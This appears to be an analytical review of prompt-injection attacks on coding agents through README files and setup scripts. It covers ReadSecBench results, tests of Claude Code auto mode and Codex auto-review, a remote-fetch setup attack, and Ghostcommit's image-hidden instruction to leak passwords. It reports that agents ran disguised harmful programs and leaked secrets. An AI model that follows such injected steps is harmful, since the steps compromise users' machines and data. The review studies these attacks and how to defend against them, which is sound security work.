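A separate test compared four models: GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b, a Gemini model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each received 150 of the altered README files in a simulated agent, whose tools included functions that would have leaked private data in a real system. An attack counted as successful if the model called one of those functions. Success rates ranged from 46% to 79%. They are not comparable with the 85%, because the model only had to call a function and no data had to leave a computer.

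Kao and colleagues also tried three other agent programs. All three attempted the harmful step, but none completed the attack. OpenDevin, an open-source coding agent, found the private file and ran the correct command to copy it to the attacker, but the command failed because OpenDevin's sandbox blocked outgoing connections. Kao and colleagues call this "a capability gap, not a security gap". This fairly describes the model, which had been fooled, but security engineers build sandboxes to block such commands.

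### What readers and scanners noticed

People who read the altered files didn't mark any of the harmful steps as suspicious either. Kao and colleagues gave 15 people at a European university, most of them graduate students in technical subjects, three README files each and asked them to find sentences that needed clarification, revision or removal. In about 53% of the 45 questionnaires, readers reported nothing abnormal. In 40% they objected only to grammar or phrasing, and in about 7% they expressed a vague unease without identifying the step.

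The researchers avoided mentioning security because they wanted to know what people notice in ordinary reading. The study therefore doesn't show what a maintainer would find when checking a pull request for attacks. A professional developer who is about to run the commands might also read more carefully than a student commenting on clarity.

To test automated detection, Kao and colleagues ran twelve scanners from the LLM Guard toolkit and six language models. Eight of the scanners caught none of the harmful steps. The table gives results for the other four and for the models. Its last column adds the false alarm rate to the miss rate for steps in the README itself. As in the earlier calculation about matched sentences, this sum would be 100% for a detector that flags files at random.

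| Detector | Harmless files flagged | Harmful step in README, flagged | Harmful step behind a link, flagged | False alarms + misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymize | 90% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| BanCode | 90% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| BanSubstrings | 70% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| PromptInjection | 30% | 30% | 30% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% | 10% |
| o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% | 20% |
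| o3-mini | 0% | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% | 110% |

The scanners mostly matched surface patterns. BanCode looked for executable code, which nearly every setup guide contains. BanSubstrings looked for listed words, including "test" and "hello".

In tests by Kao and colleagues, GPT-4o and o3 both caught 90% of the harmful steps written in the README and flagged no harmless files. For such steps, these results contradict the researchers' conclusion that no detector was reliable without too many false alarms, which they attribute to the "semantic indistinguishability" of harmful and useful instructions. The models could hardly have done this well if the two kinds of text were indistinguishable. Installing software seldom requires sending private files to a stranger, so the models had something to detect. They did much worse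 when the step was behind a link, which is unsurprising if they received only the README. The rates are rounded to the nearest 10 percentage points, and the prompt was only a one-line request to say whether the file was safe, so better prompts might improve them.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 80–90% of the README steps when asked about safety. Yet as agents, they and the other two models each called a leaking function at least 46% of the time. The two tests used different set-ups, so the gap is only suggestive, but a model may recognise a harmful step when asked about it and still carry it out while working on something else. This is a reason to make the safety check a separate query.

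### Agents that approve their own commands

ReadSecBench used models that vendors have since replaced, and newer harnesses add a separate check. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review send proposed commands to a classifier, which lets them run without asking the user unless they seem risky. According to The Hacker News, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, tested both modes in July 2026.

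In the attack described earlier, a README presents a harmful program as the project's security checker. The AI Now Institute reports that the agents tested inspected the files, judged them safe and ran them without asking the user. The researchers designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

In some runs Sonnet 5 noticed that files did not belong to the original library, and in others Opus 4.8 noticed an inconsistency between the files. Both still ran the program, so the agents sometimes had evidence against the step but gave it too little weight. The user's request to "perform security testing" did not clearly require running the code, so they could also have reviewed it without running it.

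The AI Now Institute repeated the attack "numerous times, with success" but does not give the number of runs or failures. The test shows that the attack can work on recent agents, but not how often it succeeds.

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) demonstrates an attack that careful inspection of the repository would not have been enough to detect. 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for reporting security flaws in AI systems, published the demonstration on 25 June. A user asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The agent installed the project's requirements, met an error, and ran the setup command that both the documentation and the error message recommended. That command fetched further instructions from outside the repository and ran them, which gave the attacker control of the computer with the user's permissions.

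The harmful instructions were never in the repository, and the attacker could change them at any time without editing the project. Even a correct report of what the setup command did yesterday might not describe what it does today. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show the user what a command will run, including any scripts it calls and anything those scripts download. They don't give the model version or the number of runs, so their result too shows only that the attack is possible.

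A suspicious reader could have found one warning sign in the repository, since the setup script ran whatever it received from outside. But many legitimate installers also download code and run it. A harness that blocked every such script would stop the attack, but it would also block much ordinary software.

The AI Now Institute advises organisations with safety-critical operations not to let any agent read untrusted data while the agent can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. It doesn't expect human approval to make up for the risk. Following this advice would prevent these attacks, but it would also rule out asking an agent to set up an unfamiliar project.

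### Ghostcommit and the harness

Other tests from July 2026 suggest that some agents do refuse harmful project conventions. In an attack called Ghostcommit, researchers hid an instruction in an image in a repository. It described a convention that led the agent to copy passwords into the source code in a disguised form, which anyone who could read the published code could decode.

Cyber Security News reports that the researchers tried eleven combinations of coding tool and model. Cursor leaked the whole password file with Sonnet 4.6, Composer-2 and GPT-5.5. Google's Antigravity leaked it with Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Code refused with every model tested, including Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that Sonnet read the same convention in Claude Code as in the other tools,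 but replied that exfiltrating secrets would be inappropriate.

Both articles are second-hand accounts, so the refusals they report are weaker evidence than results published with a method and run counts. If the reports are accurate, the model alone can't explain the results, because Sonnet behaved differently in different harnesses. The comparison doesn't show which part of the harness caused the difference.

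Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 refused Ghostcommit but ran the AI Now Institute's program. One likely reason is that the harm was easier to see in Ghostcommit, where the model itself had to read the passwords and write them into a file. In the AI Now test, it only had to start a program with a reassuring purpose, and the program carried out the harmful steps. The explanation also fits another case the AI Now Institute mentions, in which the maintainer of a testing library added an instruction for agents to delete tests and code, and Claude Code detected it and stopped. These cases differ in other ways too, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

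### Judging the consequence of an action

The usual proposal for cases without conflict is to judge a setup step by what it would do, rather than by whether the README has authority. Kao and colleagues call for partial trust in documentation. An agent would trust a downloaded README less than it trusts its user, look harder at any step that sends data out or runs shell commands, and ask the user before taking a sensitive action. How much it checks would depend on the possible damage, however official or polite the wording.

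A simple decision rule shows what this requires. Let q be the probability that a step is harmful, H the damage if it is, and B the benefit if it is not. Running the step is worthwhile only if

(1 − q)B > qH, or equivalently q < B ÷ (B + H).

Suppose a useful step saves 10 minutes and a harmful one causes 1,000 hours (60,000 minutes) of recovery work. The agent should run a step only if the chance of harm is below 10 ÷ 60,010, or about 1 in 6,000. In a sandbox with no passwords, the damage might be an hour spent deleting the sandbox and starting again, which raises the acceptable chance of harm to 10 ÷ 70, or 1 in 7. An agent could plausibly judge from a quick look at the script whether the risk is below 1 in 7, but not whether it is below 1 in 6,000.

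Under this rule, which judges a step by its consequences, the authority of the source is still one piece of evidence among several. A step from a known maintainer has a lower q than the same step from a stranger.

#### Auto mode in practice

Claude Code's auto mode applies a version of this idea to every tool call. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When the classifier blocks an action, the model tries a safer approach or prompts the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

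Anthropic compared the classifier with people by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is strong evidence against relying on routine approval, but weaker evidence about harmful setup steps, because the danger in the study was visible in the command, while a harmful step like "run scripts/check.sh" would look harmless. Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier wrongly blocked harmless commands.

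In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, 72 prompt-injection scenarios ran ten times each.

| Model and harness | Classifier off | Classifier on |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% (average) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero result covers 720 attempts on each of three models, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. It is weak evidence about the classifier, because almost no attacks succeeded without it. The Codex figures are more informative, since reviewing each action cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds, although OpenAI released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures. The attackers had tuned their texts against Claude Opus 4.7, not the models in the test, and the scenarios ran through a browser integration, which is quite different from installation commands in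 a README.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but asks for independent confirmation. As an example of an attack that auto mode might not stop, he describes a documented test procedure that begins by using a small malicious package to download model files. The download looks like an ordinary part of running the tests.

Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the attack succeeded in three of five runs, and that two configurations of a variant succeeded in three and four of five. Rehberger cautions that these samples are too small to give a general success rate, but they do show that the zero from the commissioned test doesn't extend to every attack. Willison (2026) reports that in a few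 runs Claude noticed the malicious process and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Stopping a process can destroy someone's work, but here it would have limited the damage, and the classifier didn't tell the two situations apart.

### What the agent would need to know about check.sh

The classifier can judge consequences only from the information it receives. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context. Its input now includes the repository's current state and whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those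 the earlier version had caught.

For the check.sh sentence, the agent would need several facts that are not in the README.

| What the agent needs to know | Where it could look | What might still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| What the script runs | The script and every program it calls | A program may come without readable source code |
| What it downloads | The address in the script and the file found there | The file may be different next time |
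| What it can reach | The harness's sandbox and permission settings | Passwords may be stored where the agent has not looked |
| Where it sends data | The destination address | The address doesn't show whether the user would agree |
| Whether the task needs it | The user's request and the project's automated tests | The user may never have heard of the script |

An agent can read check.sh and see whether it sends a password file to an unknown address, but reading isn't enough if the script starts a program the agent can't read. The agent can refuse to run scripts it doesn't understand, or ask about them, and accept some false alarms on complicated but harmless ones. This doesn't require a method for determining what every possible program will do from its code, which Rice's theorem shows is impossible.

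If the agent inspects a downloaded file and the setup script then downloads it again, an attacker can supply a harmless version for the inspection and a harmful one afterwards. The harness can prevent this by saving one copy, checking it, and running that same copy with the network disconnected. Setup steps that need a live connection can't run this way, and the check may still miss harmful code.

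The agent could also run check.sh in a disposable sandbox and record which files it opens and which connections it attempts. This would expose a script that tries to read passwords during the test, but it can't prove that a script is harmless, because the script might act differently on another day or on a machine with real data.

Even an agent that knows everything a setup step does can't always tell whether it is harmful. Suppose that check.sh runs the tests and uploads a report listing the project's files and the results. The upload reveals nothing new if the project is open source, but it could be a leak if the project is a company's unreleased product. The script may involve no deception in either case, and whether the upload is acceptable depends on whether the owner of the code agreed to it. The agent therefore still needs permission based on the user's authority over their own data,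 which a user or administrator can record in advance as a list of permitted destinations.

### A study that would settle the question

ReadSecBench compares README files that contain a harmful step with versions that lack it. A better test of judgement would use pairs of projects with the same README and user request, differing only in what the recommended step does. In one project of each pair the step would be useful, and in the other it would imitate harm in a safe, measurable way, such as by sending a dummy password to the researchers' server.

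The researchers would vary whether the harmful and useful steps differed in the script itself, in a program the script calls, in a file it downloads, or in whether the user had approved the destination. They would run current agents in several harnesses, with the classifier on and off, and keep the sandbox and permissions the same. This would avoid the problem with Ghostcommit, where the harness and its checks changed together.

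Let U be the share of useful steps that an agent runs and A the share of harmful ones. The score is

J = U − A.

An agent that ran 95% of the useful steps and 2% of the harmful ones would score 93 percentage points. An agent that ran everything or refused everything would score zero. If an agent has no access to the difference between a useful project and a harmful one, it must run the steps in both at the same rate on average, and so score zero. The score would therefore also show how far into a chain of scripts and downloads the agent can still tell useful steps from harmful ones.

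Ruling out an attack success rate above 1% takes around 300 independent attacks, even if none of them succeeds. These should come from many different projects, since repeating one attack 300 times mostly measures how well that attack works. Attackers should also get a stated number of tries to revise each project against the agent being tested.

Professional developers should take part too. One group would just set up the projects, and another would have the same amount of time but know that some steps might be harmful. Comparing the two groups' scores would show how much of the failure in the clarity study came from the task the readers were given.

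A high score on every kind of difference against adaptive attackers would mean that agents can follow unfamiliar documentation by judging what each step does. If the score stayed high for harm written openly in a script but fell towards zero for harm in downloaded code, operators could let agents handle scripts they can read on their own, but would have to confine the rest.
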